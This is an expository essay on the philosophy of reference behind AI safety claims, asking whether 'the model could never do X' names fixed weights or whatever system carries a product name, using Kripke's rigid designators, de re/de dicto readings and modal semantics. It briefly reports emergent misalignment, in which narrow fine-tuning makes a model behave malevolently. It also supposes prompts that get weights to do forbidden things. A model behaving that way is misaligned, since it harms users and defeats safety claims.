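# What "the model" refers to in safety claims: rigid and descriptive readings across checkpoints, fine-tunes and versions

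## Weights, product names and two kinds of reference

When a developer launches an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it may tell the public that "the model could never do X". "The model" can mean one particular set of learned numbers, or whatever system carries the product's name at the time and in the circumstances under discussion. Philosophers of language have studied phrases with this double use since Bertrand Russell's 1905 paper "On Denoting", and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI systems.

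Suppose the claim at the launch is that the model could never guide a novice through making a nerve agent. An auditor who spent the previous month testing the system takes the claim to be about the system she tested. A hospital's purchasing officer, about to sign a three-year contract, takes it to be about the service his staff will use under that name until the contract ends. Eight months later, the developer puts a more capable system behind the same name, and the new system does give such guidance. The purchasing officer will say the claim has turned out false. The auditor can reply that nobody has shown it to be false of the system she tested. They may agree on every fact about both systems and still disagree about whether the claim is true, because they take "the model" to refer to different things.

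### How a hosted model is made and named

A language model starts as an architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, and a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's output by some measure. The architecture and weights together determine the function the model computes, so changing the weights normally changes the function, even if no user would notice.

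Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. The developer picks one checkpoint, usually trains it further on narrower material, and releases the result. Training an existing set of weights further produces a fine-tune, and some fine-tunes are sold under separate names. For example, OpenAI described its "codex-mini-latest" as a fine-tuned version of another of its models, o4-mini, for use in a command-line coding tool.

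A version is a release that the developer distinguishes from others by number or date. It may differ from the previous version in its weights, its safeguards or both, and the number alone does not show which. A developer can also change a system without giving it a new number. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and for outside programmers, but did not change the name.

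Most customers of a hosted model never hold its weights. They send requests to the provider's servers, and each request includes an identifier, a short string that specifies which model should answer. A snapshot is an identifier, usually with a date in it, that the provider promises to keep pointing at the same model. An alias is an identifier that the provider may point at a different snapshot at any time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot, while the shorter "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. In 2025 Anthropic recommended aliases for experiments and specific dated versions for finished applications, which need consistent behaviour.

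A date in an identifier is only a rough guide to which kind of identifier it is. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has issued identifiers without dates, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", and it says that a common misconception is that these track the newest release. Each is a snapshot, and an updated model gets a new identifier. Similarly, on OpenAI's documentation page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the undated "gpt-6-astra" is both the default snapshot and the only entry in the list of snapshots and aliases.

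Providers' own labels can also be misleading. OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" beside "chat-latest" in its *Changelog*, but warns customers in the same entries that the underlying model will change regularly, so "chat-latest" is an alias in the sense used here. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. OpenAI's description of what it points to also changed over the summer, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying subscribers. Another alias, "gpt-5.6", points to "gpt-5.6-sol", although the GPT-5.6 family also includes models called Terra and Luna. Someone who claims that "GPT-5.6 could never do X" may therefore mean one model or all three.

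The system behind the identifier includes more than a set of weights. A model's scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that supplies it with prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. OpenAI's Agents API, in public beta since September 2026, runs a model inside a harness that OpenAI manages. A scaffold can make a large difference to a model's performance. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had language models negotiate job offers against copies of themselves, first without a harness and then with one that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. Claude Opus 4.5 reached on average 80% of the greatest possible joint gain without the harness and about 90% with it. GPT-5, already at 96%, gained one point. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so a score reported for "the model" is ambiguous unless the report also states whether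 the harness was used.

The configuration is everything that answers a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, include any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation. Their list includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider or a customer places before the user's text), retrieval of outside documents, tools, safety filters, sampling settings, hardware, serving software and the routing that decides which machine or model receives the request. These parts can change separately. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each identifier but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Its promise about a snapshot therefore covers the weights and some of their settings, but not the whole configuration.

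Ristea and Mavroudis put the relation between name and thing as a function. An identifier *i*, used in a context *c*, resolves to a configuration *s*:

r(i; c) = s

The context can include the time, the user, the region, the type of account and the path the request takes. An identifier may also resolve to nothing, for example if the provider has withdrawn it. An identifier is stable over a range of contexts if it resolves to the same configuration in all of them. On this account, a safety claim refers to the configuration that somebody evaluated. The identifier is only a means of finding that configuration, and for a hosted system it may resolve to a different one next month, or to different ones for two users on the same day.

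### Possible situations and rigid designators

The word "could" extends a claim from what has happened to what would happen if things were otherwise. Philosophers usually call these alternatives possible worlds. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, thought "counterfactual situation" a less misleading term and explained the idea with two dice. Dice A and B can land in thirty-six ways, one of which is actual. The other thirty-five are states the same two dice might have been in, so we don't need to imagine thirty-five other pairs of dice. It would also be a confusion to ask how we can tell which die is A in the state where A shows six and B shows five, because we specified that state by saying what each die shows.

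Possible situations for an AI model work the same way. An engineer can describe one as "these weights receive this prompt with the filters switched off". She does not then need to inspect the imagined system to check whether its weights are the ones she meant. She can also leave out the rest of the world, since Kripke notes that a situation need only cover the features relevant to the problem.

A definite description is a phrase of the form "the F", such as "the tallest man in Iowa" or "the model behind this product name". On Russell's analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004), a speaker who says that the F is G claims that there is an F, that there is at most one, and that whatever is F is G. This analysis doesn't tie the phrase to a particular object, so the phrase can pick out different things in different situations, depending on what is uniquely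 F in each.

Names seem to refer differently from descriptions. The standard example is "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as people saw it in the evening. Venus also happens to fit the description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, that description might have picked out Mars instead. But when we say that Hesperus is faint in that situation, we are still talking about Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as a term that designates the same object in every possible world in which that object exists and never designates anything else. On Kripke's view, "Hesperus" is rigid, unlike the description.

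Kripke offers an informal test: if the sentence "something other than N might have been N" has a true reading, N is not rigid. "The US president in 1970" is not rigid, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the 1968 election, and then someone other than the actual president in 1970 would have been president. But nobody other than Richard Nixon might have been Nixon.

Rigidity concerns how we use a word when we describe other possible situations, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about what people in those situations would call things. Nixon's parents might have given him another name, and in saying so we use "Nixon" to talk about him. Similarly, a developer might have launched a certain set of weights under a different brand, and we can describe that possibility with the name the weights actually got.

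Some descriptions are also rigid, because only one thing could ever satisfy them. "The smallest prime", for example, designates two in every possible situation. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is probably a description by content, such as "the weights whose file has this cryptographic hash". Unlike an identifier assigned by a provider, a hash is a short string computed from the file itself, so a different file will, for practical purposes, have a different hash.

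### Rigidity over time

For claims about AI systems, time matters at least as much as unrealised possibilities, because "never" covers future dates. The distinction between rigid and non-rigid phrases also applies across time. "Barack Obama" stands for the same man in 2010 and in 2020, while "the president of the United States" picks out whoever holds the office on the date in question. "The model behind chat-latest" also describes a role, meaning a position that different things can fill in turn.

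Logicians who build languages for reasoning about change have to keep track of the difference. *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics* (Artale, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the General Chair of KR, a recurring conference on knowledge representation. In 2024 the chair was a man called Pierre. If Pierre works in Europe and always will, it follows that the General Chair of KR works in Europe now, but not that the General Chair always will, because somebody else will have the job. An inference about a hosted model can fail in the same way. From "these weights will never do X" and "these weights are the model behind chat-latest", we can conclude that the model behind chat-latest does not do X today. To conclude that it never will, we need a further premise about what the provider will put there next.

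Adding a date to a description stops its referent from varying over time, but does not make the description rigid. Kripke's example is "the President of the U.S. in 1970". The phrase picks out Nixon whether someone says it in 1970 or in 2026, but Humphrey might have been president in 1970. The same holds for "the model that the developer released under this identifier on September 29, 2025". If the provider keeps its word, that phrase leads to the same weights on every later date, which is what most customers want from a snapshot. But the developer might have chosen a different checkpoint that day, and in that possible situation the phrase picks out the other checkpoint.

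A name that keeps referring to one thing over time also presupposes that there is one continuing thing to refer to. This is easy to accept for a fixed set of weights, but people disagree about whether a product that has gone through several sets of weights is one continuing thing. One of the views described below depends on the answer.

### De re and de dicto

A sentence that combines a description with a word like "could", "might" or "will" can have two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* gives the example "the shortest spy might not have been a spy". On the de re reading (Latin for "about the thing"), we find the person who is in fact the shortest spy and ask what might have happened to her. She might have become a dentist instead, so the sentence is true. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), we look in each possible situation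 for whoever is the shortest spy there and ask whether that person is not a spy. That is impossible, so the sentence is false. Sentences about time can have the same two readings. "The shortest spy was once not a spy" is true on the de re reading, because she was not always a spy, but absurd on the de dicto reading.

The sentence "the model behind chat-latest could never write a working computer virus" has two readings. The de re reading is about the weights behind that alias today, and it rules out every situation in which those weights write a virus. The de dicto reading rules out every situation in which whatever model is behind the alias in that situation writes one. The de re reading can be true and the de dicto reading false if the provider might later move the alias to a more capable model. The reverse is also possible, because thieves might copy today's weights and get them to write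 a virus on their own machines, where the weights are no longer behind the alias, while every model the provider puts behind it refuses.

Philosophers draw the distinction in more than one way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a syntactic, a semantic and a metaphysical version:

- Syntactically, a sentence is de re if a pronoun or variable inside the reach of a word like "possibly" gets its reference from a phrase outside it, as in "the shortest spy is such that possibly *she* is not a spy".
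- Semantically, a sentence is de re if one can replace a phrase in it with another phrase for the same thing and never turn a truth into a falsehood.
- Metaphysically, an attribution is de re if it ascribes a property directly to an object, however anyone describes that object.

Below, "de re" and "de dicto" are used in the semantic sense unless otherwise stated, because anyone can test a published claim for that distinction. Suppose the alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" currently points to the snapshot of September 29, 2025, and someone says, "One day the model behind claude-sonnet-4-5 may have a later date than that." If Anthropic might yet issue another snapshot of that version, the sentence has a true reading. Replacing the alias with the full dated identifier makes the sentence false, because that snapshot will never have a later date than its own. Since the replacement changed the sentence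 from true to false, the true reading was de dicto. On the de re reading, the sentence is false both before and after the replacement.

Kripke observes that when a name is rigid, the two readings of a simple sentence governed by "possibly" or "necessarily" are equivalent, setting aside situations in which the thing named does not exist. We can pick out Nixon and then consider what might have happened, or consider what might have happened and then look for Nixon, and the result is the same. The same holds for "always" and "never" when a name is rigid over time. So if "the model" in a safety claim rigidly names a set of weights, across situations and dates, the auditor and the purchasing officer have one claim to assess. If it describes a role, they have two, and evidence for one may not settle the other.

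## The possible readings of "the model could never do X"

"Could" covers a range of possible situations, and "never" covers a range of dates. Across each range, "the model" can refer either to the same set of weights or to whichever weights have the product's name in each case. These two choices give the sentence four readings.

### Four readings in symbols

Let n(t, w) be the weights that carry the name at time t in situation w, and let a = n(now, actual) be the weights that carry it here and now. R is the set of admitted circumstances, the situations that "could" ranges over, and t ranges over all times from now on. X(s, t, w) means that the weights s do X if somebody runs them at t under the conditions in w. The "if" is needed because some readings concern weights in situations where the developer never released them.

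Linguists call a function like n an intension. In their lecture notes, von Fintel and Heim define an expression's intension as a function from each possible world to whatever the expression picks out in that world. They assume that for a proper name the function always returns the same individual. The function n also takes a time, and it may return different weights for different inputs. A speaker can leave both inputs free, hold one fixed, or hold both fixed. The four readings below apply these standard tools to AI products and do not come from the AI literature. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

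| Reading | In symbols | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(a, t, w) | The weights that carry the name today would not do X at any time in any admitted situation. |
| Bearer | ∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(n(t, w), t, w) | Whatever weights carry the name at some time in some admitted situation would not do X then and there. |
| Schedule | ∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(n(t, actual), t, w) | None of the weights that the developer will in fact put behind the name would do X while they carry it, whatever else were different. |
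| Launch | ∀w∈R ∀t ¬X(n(now, w), t, w) | Whatever weights the developer might have had behind the name today would not do X, today or later. |

The words "now" and "actually" can mark the difference in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the poet Petrarch, who wrote the epic *Africa*. It is doubtful that the famous humanist most closely associated with the Italian Renaissance will always be someone who wrote *Africa*, because Lorenzo Valla, who did not write it, may one day overtake Petrarch. But "the famous humanist *now* most closely associated" keeps referring to Petrarch even if Valla overtakes him. Similarly, "the model now behind the name" gives the launch reading, and "the model actually behind the name" gives the schedule reading. Using both words gives the fixed reading, and using neither gives the bearer reading.

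Different people need different readings. The auditor who tested a system last month can vouch for the fixed reading at most. The hospital's purchasing officer needs the schedule reading, because he will get whatever the developer actually ships during his contract. A regulator deciding whether to license the developer may want the bearer reading, which also covers releases the developer might make but won't. The launch reading is the least common, but it matters to someone who is reviewing how the developer chose its checkpoint and wants to know whether the other candidates would have been safe too.

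### A worked case

Suppose it is January, and a company sells a model under the name Orrery, currently with weights a. In July the company will replace them with weights b. We consider only one alternative situation, in which the company chose checkpoint c for the launch and still serves c in July.

| | January (now) | July |
|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | a | b |
| Other situation | c | c |

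In both situations, a prompt that gets exactly one of the three sets of weights to do X has become public by July. Nobody knows the prompt in January, and nothing else gets any of the three to do X. Whether "Orrery could never do X" is true depends on the reading and on which weights the prompt works on.

| The prompt works only on | Fixed | Bearer | Schedule | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | true | false | false | true |
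| a | false | true | true | false |
| c | true | false | true | false |

If the prompt works on b, the claim is false on the bearer and schedule readings, because b carries the name in July and does X. The claim is true on the fixed reading, because today's weights never do X. It is also true on the launch reading, which considers only the weights that carry the name in January. Those are a and c in the two situations, and neither does X.

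Suppose instead that the prompt works on a and not on b. All four truth values then reverse. The claim is false on the fixed and launch readings, because today's weights would do X in July if anyone ran them. It is true on the bearer reading, because the name has moved by July to b, which resists the prompt. At every moment and in both situations, whatever carries the name does not do X, although anyone who had kept a copy of a could still use the prompt to make it do X.

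When the prompt works on c, the schedule reading is true and the bearer reading is false. The company will never release c, so nothing on its actual schedule does X. But it could have released c, in which case Orrery would do X in July.

### Which readings follow from which

There are twelve ways to infer one of the four readings from another, and for ten of them the table has a row where the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The table has no counterexample to the other two, from bearer to schedule and from launch to fixed, but both can fail if the prompt becomes public only in the other situation. Suppose it does, and that it works on b. The bearer reading is then true, because b carries the name only where nobody has the prompt. But the schedule reading is false, because it also covers b under the conditions of the other situation, where b does X. If the prompt works on a instead,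 the launch reading is true and the fixed reading is false, by the same reasoning. So in general no reading entails any other.

An auditor might well object to the row in which the prompt works on a. If a prompt gets those weights to do X in July, it would have done so in January had somebody thought of it, and a claim about what the model *could* do should allow for that. We can meet the objection by enlarging R. Let it include every combination of a release history with a way of using the weights, and let every way of using them be open at every date. It no longer matters when or where a set of weights carries the name, only whether it does X under some admitted use. The readings then differ only in which weights they cover:

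- fixed: a
- schedule: a and b
- launch: a and c
- bearer: a, b and c

A claim that covers more weights entails a claim that covers fewer. The bearer reading now entails the other three, and the schedule and launch readings each entail the fixed reading but remain independent of each other. This holds for any product, as long as R includes the actual release history. It also removes the surprising row, because a prompt that works on *a* makes the claim false on all four readings.

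Many people probably have this ordering in mind when they assume that a promise about the product is stronger than one about the weights. The assumption is correct only if R is as broad as it is here. If the claim covers only what users will know or have access to at each date, the promise about the product can be true while the promise about today's weights is false.

All four readings agree for every X if and only if n(t, w) = a for every t and every w in R, which means that the same weights carry the name at every date in every admitted situation. If other weights carry the name at even one date in one admitted situation, we can describe a behaviour that only those weights would show at that date in that situation. For that behaviour, the fixed reading is true and the bearer reading is false. When n varies, the readings may still agree for a particular X, for example if none of the weights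 in question ever does X.

Some of the readings agree under weaker conditions. The fixed and schedule readings agree if the provider never moves the name. The fixed and launch readings agree if every admitted situation has the same weights behind the name today. If a provider keeps its promise about a snapshot, the first condition holds, but the second may not.

### What "could" ranges over

Two people may agree on what "the model" refers to and still disagree about whether it could do X, because they have different circumstances in mind. One is considering everything a user might type, while the other is also considering what happens after a customer fine-tunes the weights or connects them to a web browser and a code interpreter.

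The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977) argued in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* that "must" and "can" relate what someone says to a body of information, which the speaker often leaves unstated. Roughly, something must be so if it follows logically from that information, and can be so if it is compatible with it. A phrase beginning "in view of" can make the information explicit, and Kratzer calls what such a phrase identifies a conversational background. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example "In view of what the law provides, John must go to jail", which is true if John goes to jail in every world compatible with what the law provides. "In view of the available evidence, John might have been the murderer" is true if he is the murderer in at least one world compatible with the evidence.

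On this account, "the model could never do X" is incomplete until we know what it is in view of. Three backgrounds are common in claims about AI systems:

- Prompts only: any text a user might send, with everything else as the provider set it up.
- Prompts and fine-tuning: the same, plus any further training within some budget. "The weights a do X" then means that a, or some fine-tune made from a within the budget, does X.
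- Prompts and tools: any text, plus a scaffold that lets the weights search, run code or call themselves repeatedly.

A background can rank situations as well as exclude them. In *Modality and Language*, an encyclopedia entry by the linguist Kai von Fintel, the meaning of a modal word depends on three factors: its strength (possibility, necessity or something in between), the situations that are accessible, and an ordering of those situations. In one example, Robin has double-parked, and Robin pays a fine in all of the accessible situations that rank highest under the traffic bylaws. It is therefore true that Robin must pay, even though Robin gets away with it in other accessible situations. A developer who writes that its model could never do X "in normal use" is also relying on an ordering. Some prompts may get the model to do X, but the developer treats them as too contrived to count.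 R here is the set of situations that remain after both kinds of restriction.

Kratzer devotes the second half of her article to a problem with the simple definitions. Everything follows logically from a contradiction, so by these definitions, if the background information is inconsistent, everything "must" be so. Safety claims can go wrong in the same way. If a developer's stated assumptions can't all be true together, no situation satisfies them and R is empty. "The model could never do X" is then true on all four readings for any X, so the customer learns nothing from it.

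Neither the choice of R nor the choice of reading settles the other. Suppose we change the Orrery example so that neither a nor b does X in response to any prompt alone, fine-tuning gets only a to do X, and tools get only b to do X. On the fixed reading, the claim is true if R covers only prompts, false if it covers prompts and fine-tuning, and true if it covers prompts and tools. But if R covers prompts and tools, the claim is false on the bearer reading, because b will carry the name in July.

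Kripke makes a similar point about possible worlds in general, saying that essentially all the questions about rigid designators remain the same if the worlds are restricted to a narrower class. But the choice of R can reduce the number of readings. If the admitted situations differ only in what users do, the developer's releases are the same in all of them. The bearer reading then agrees with the schedule reading, and the launch reading with the fixed one, leaving two readings that differ over time.

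Enlarging R makes a "could never" claim harder to satisfy. If the claim is true for prompts and fine-tuning, it is also true for prompts only, on the same reading. But neither of the two larger sets includes the other, so evidence about fine-tuning doesn't establish whether the claim holds with tools.

### Is rigidity only wide scope?

A speaker can express the fixed reading by using "the model" either as a rigid designator or as a description with wide scope over "could" and "never". The second option produces the de re reading, on which the sentence amounts to "the weights now behind the name are such that they could never do X".

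Scope can also produce the other readings. We get the bearer reading if the description stays inside the scope of both "could" and "never". "At no time will the model be such that it could do X" gives the schedule reading, because we find the referent after choosing a time but before considering other situations. "In no admitted situation is the model such that it will ever do X" gives the launch reading, because we find the referent after choosing a situation but before considering different times.

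The philosopher Michael Dummett argued in his 1973 book *Frege* that this is all there is to rigidity. On his account, to call a name rigid is only to say that our language has a convention of reading names with wide scope over words like "could". Kripke, in the preface he later added to *Naming and Necessity*, called this a technical error. He pointed to two sentences that contain no such word:

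- Aristotle was fond of dogs.
- The last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs.

Suppose somebody else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity. The first sentence would correctly describe that situation if and only if Aristotle himself liked dogs in it, and the second if and only if the other person did. A convention about scope over "could" can't explain this difference, because neither sentence contains "could". Kripke concedes that the past tense may raise scope questions of its own, but these don't concern possibility, and reading the verb as tenseless avoids them.

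He also gives an example in which the scope of "might" cannot vary. One person says, "Aristotle was fond of dogs." Another replies, "That's not the case, though it might have been." The "might" applies to the whole first statement, yet the only relevant situations are still those in which Aristotle himself is fond of dogs.

We can apply this test to AI products, where plain statements are at least as common as claims about what could happen. Suppose the documentation for Orrery says, "Orrery does not do X." If the company had launched c instead, and c does X, would what it says have been false? If "Orrery" rigidly names a, the answer is no, because the sentence is about a. If the name stands for whatever the company sells as Orrery, the answer is yes. The test makes the question precise but doesn't settle it, because competent speakers could reasonably give either answer about a product name,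 whereas nearly everyone has a firm answer about Aristotle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's arguments seem to have persuaded most of his audience, and Dummett modified his view in response. Its entry on descriptions adds an argument from the philosopher Scott Soames. Suppose we say that Smith might have believed that Aristotle was wise. If "Aristotle" is a disguised description, it has to take scope outside "might" to keep us talking about the right man, but it also has to stay inside "believed" to capture how Smith thinks of him, and it can't do both.

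Other defenders of the description theory tried adding "actual" to the description, which makes it rigid without any appeal to scope. A university handout, *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), raises a difficulty. If the sun had contained one extra molecule, people who believe that Aristotle was a philosopher would surely still have believed it. But if "Aristotle" means "the actual such-and-such", the belief is partly about our world, and people in that other world would have no reason to hold beliefs about ours.

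Dummett's later defence bears more directly on safety claims. He distinguished the content of a sentence asserted on its own from what it contributes to longer sentences. "The model behind Orrery does not do X" and "the model now behind Orrery does not do X" arguably tell today's customer the same thing. But if "it will always be the case that" is added to the front of each, the two sentences are about different models once the company replaces the weights. Philosophers still dispute whether this distinction saves the description theory. If Dummett is right about ordinary assertion, though, a customer can understand a developer's plain statement and still not know which "could never" claim the developer would endorse.

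### Quine's doubt and Plantinga's answer

The fixed reading is de re, because it ascribes a possibility, or the lack of one, to the weights themselves. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that such ascriptions make sense. *De Re Modality in the Late 20th Century* (Divers 2017) sets out Quine's best-known argument, which dates from when astronomers counted Pluto as a planet. The number of planets is 9, and 9 is necessarily greater than 7. But it seems false that the number of planets is necessarily greater than 7, since there might have been fewer planets. The same number appears to have the property under one description and lack it under another. Quine concluded that being necessarily greater than 7 depends on how we refer to the number, and so is not a trait of the number itself.

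Quine made the same point about people. One might say that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and that the reverse is true of cyclists. Quine saw no sense in calling some attributes of a cycling mathematician necessary and others contingent, unless we favour one of the two descriptions. A sceptic could likewise say that whether the weights a could have failed a test for X depends on how we describe them. They couldn't have if we describe them as "the model that passed every test for X", but they could have if we describe them as "the model the company launched in January".

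In *De Re et De Dicto*, Alvin Plantinga replied that such arguments confuse two readings. Someone might argue that the number of apostles, which is 12, could have been 11, that 11 is prime, and that the number of apostles could therefore have been prime. There could have been just 11 apostles, but the actual number is 12, and 12 could not have been 11 or prime. The argument seems to work only because we move from the claim that there could have been 11 apostles to the claim that 12 could have been 11. Plantinga answers Quine's cyclist example in a similar way. It is necessary that all cyclists are two-legged (at least if they are well-formed, he adds), but we need not accept that each person who cycles is necessarily two-legged.

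It is easy to make the same slide with AI models by arguing, "The model behind Orrery could have been c, and c does X, so the model behind Orrery could do X." Although c might have carried the name, it doesn't follow that a, which does carry it, could have been c or could do what c does. The conclusion is true on the bearer reading, provided R includes the situation in which c carries the name and does X, but the argument doesn't establish it on the fixed reading.

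Plantinga also argued that necessity in things is no more obscure than necessity in propositions. An object has a property essentially if it could not have lacked it, and a proposition is necessary if it could not have been false. For those who find only necessary propositions clear, he tried to explain essential properties in terms of them. But there are many propositions to choose from, because the same object can be referred to in different ways. Jim Whittaker was both the tallest conqueror of Everest and the manager of an equipment cooperative, and his name and the two descriptions each give a different proposition about his height. Plantinga's solution, roughly, is to use a proper name. Socrates is essentially rational if he is rational and the proposition "Socrates lacks rationality" is necessarily false. If an object has no name, we can give it one.

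Engineers can name a particular set of weights, and a cryptographic hash of the file works almost as well as a name. If "a" stands for that file, and not for any role it fills, the fixed reading requires "a does X" to be false in every situation under consideration.

Another reason to think Quine's argument doesn't affect most claims about weights is that, as Divers explains, it targeted analytic necessity, which comes from the meanings of words. Quine distinguished this from the physical and causal necessity that scientists talk about. Whether a set of weights does X in response to a prompt is a question about computation and causes. If R includes only prompts, and we hold the settings and random seed constant, the claim is that a particular function never returns a certain kind of output. This is an ordinary generalisation over inputs, and its truth doesn't depend on whether we identify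 the weights as "the model behind Orrery" or by their hash.

Divers thinks Quine's insights were sound, and he notes that Quine did not claim to have refuted the idea of necessity independent of language. Quine objected that this idea requires us to treat some ways of specifying a thing as better guides to its nature than others. We face that choice with claims about weights once R includes fine-tuning. If we specify a as an exact list of numbers, a fine-tune is a different thing made from a. If we specify a as the outcome of a particular training effort, fine-tuning looks more like something that happens to a, as illness or education happens to a person. Whether "a could do X after fine-tuning" is literally about a depends on which specification is right, and therefore on whether those weights could have been different.

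## The view that the phrase names a fixed set of weights

The simplest account is that "the model" works like a person's name and refers to the same set of weights in every situation and at every date. "The model could never do X" can then only be a claim about those weights. Hardly anyone has defended this in print as a view about safety claims. The best case for it draws on how people test AI systems and on the philosophy of names.

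### Tests reach only the weights they ran on

Suppose an auditor sends ten thousand prompts to the weights a and never observes behavior X. She can use the results to draw conclusions about prompts she didn't try, because the same function would answer them. To conclude anything about the weights b, she also needs the premise that b resembles a in whatever way matters for X, and her tests give her no evidence for that premise.

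The premise can fail even when b is made from a. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes cases of "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave malevolently in unrelated contexts.

Comparing weights doesn't help much in telling whether two models behave alike. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) applies four similarity measures to pairs of related Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-7B and its variant trained to follow instructions. Every score for these pairs is between 0.998 and 1.000. The measures are meant to detect common ancestry, so high scores are the desired result. But a model that only continues text behaves very differently from one that carries out requests, and the scores barely reflect that difference.

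This argument is not a proof, because it concerns what the auditor is entitled to say. People often claim more than their evidence supports, and that doesn't change what their words mean. But when a sentence is ambiguous, we normally take the speaker to be making the claim she has grounds for. If a developer announces that "the model could never do X" beside a table of test results, it is natural to take the announcement to be about the weights that were tested.

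### Naming the weights without describing them

A name also suits this kind of claim because it doesn't describe what the weights do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* illustrates the argument with Socrates. If "Socrates" meant "the teacher of Plato and Xenophon", we would know without historical research that Socrates taught Plato. In fact, documents might turn up showing that he died before Plato was born. Similarly, if "Orrery" meant "the model that refuses to help with nerve agents", nobody would need to test whether Orrery refuses, because the claim would be true by definition and therefore worthless to a customer.

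A name can also refer to something that its users have false beliefs about. Many people would identify Columbus as the first European to visit the Americas, which he wasn't, but they are still talking about Columbus. Likewise, a customer who wrongly thinks that Orrery got the top score on a benchmark is still talking about Orrery.

A file hash is a label with almost no descriptive content. SHA-256, a common way to compute one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody can work out from those characters what the model does, but anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. The version-control software Git also identifies each commit by a hash. It computes this hash from the state of a whole folder, the author, the date and the previous commit. The hash can therefore identify the settings files along with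 the weights, and two different commits can contain the same weights.

"The file with this hash" is still a description, though in practice a rigid one. A developer who wants a true name can use the hash once to identify the file, then call that file "a" from then on. Kripke allowed for this when he distinguished using a description to fix a name's reference from using it to give the name's meaning.

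Kripke also sketched how a name reaches people who have never met its bearer. Someone first names the thing, by pointing at it or describing it, in what he called an initial baptism. Others hear the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that what the name refers to depends on the person the speaker actually learned it from, even if the speaker is mistaken about who that was.

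A model release is much like a baptism. At launch, the developer picks out a checkpoint, names it and announces it. Journalists, resellers and customers then adopt the name. The hospital's purchasing officer may never have heard of weights, but he can refer to checkpoint a because his use of "Orrery" goes back through a sales representative and a press release to the launch.

The chain breaks if somebody gives an existing name to something else. Kripke's example is a person who hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it for a pet aardvark. On the fixed view, a company that gives an old name to new weights similarly performs a second baptism, which creates a second name with the same spelling. What the company said about Orrery in January was about a, and it is still about a after the change in July.

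This works less well for people who never hear of the second baptism. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he heard and applied the name to the island, although he meant to use it as others did, and it has named the island ever since. Users who call whatever answers them "Orrery" may unintentionally move that name in the same way. If enough of them do, the fixed view will be wrong about what the name means now, even if it was right at launch.

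Where the view holds, findings carry over easily from one name to another. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. Astronomers had to discover this, but on Kripke's account it could not have been otherwise, because both names are rigid. Test reports often use an internal codename, so an auditor might test a model called Comet in December that the company launches as Orrery in January. Somebody has to check that Comet is Orrery, perhaps by comparing hashes. After that, it follows that Orrery could never do anything Comet could never do. The inference would be unsafe if "Comet" meant "whatever the company is testing" or "Orrery" meant "whatever it sells".

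### Chalmers's definition of a model

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, comes closest in print to defining what such a name would stand for. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he takes a model to be the abstract function defined by a given architecture and set of weights. This definition draws slightly fewer distinctions than a hash does. If an engineer swaps two units within a layer, along with all their connections, the file and its hash change but the function stays the same, so Chalmers's definition counts the two files as one model. The difference hardly matters for safety claims, since the two files give the same outputs apart from rounding.

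Chalmers offered the definition while asking what people are talking to when they talk to a language model, not as an account of safety claims. He thinks they are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin give his three reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract object that need not exist anywhere in the world, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for it to have a coherent character.

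These reasons count for much less against the model as the subject of a safety claim. If a claim says "never", it helps for its subject not to change. Claims about all admitted prompts are needed because behaviour varies between contexts. The model's abstractness is a more awkward problem. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that weights are only numbers and can't compute anything until hardware runs them, so they can't harm anyone on their own. But the fixed reading already allows for this, because it concerns what the weights would do if somebody ran them.

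Congdon objects that "the model" has become more fluid than Chalmers assumes. Some versions of GPT-5 send individual messages to different internal models, and Congdon thinks one could alternate between two companies' models for each token (a word or part of a word) and still get coherent text, though he hasn't tried it. On the fixed view, a claim about such a product has to name each set of weights, because no single set produces all the output. Testing each set separately would still not show how the two behave when alternated.

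### Could the same weights have been different?

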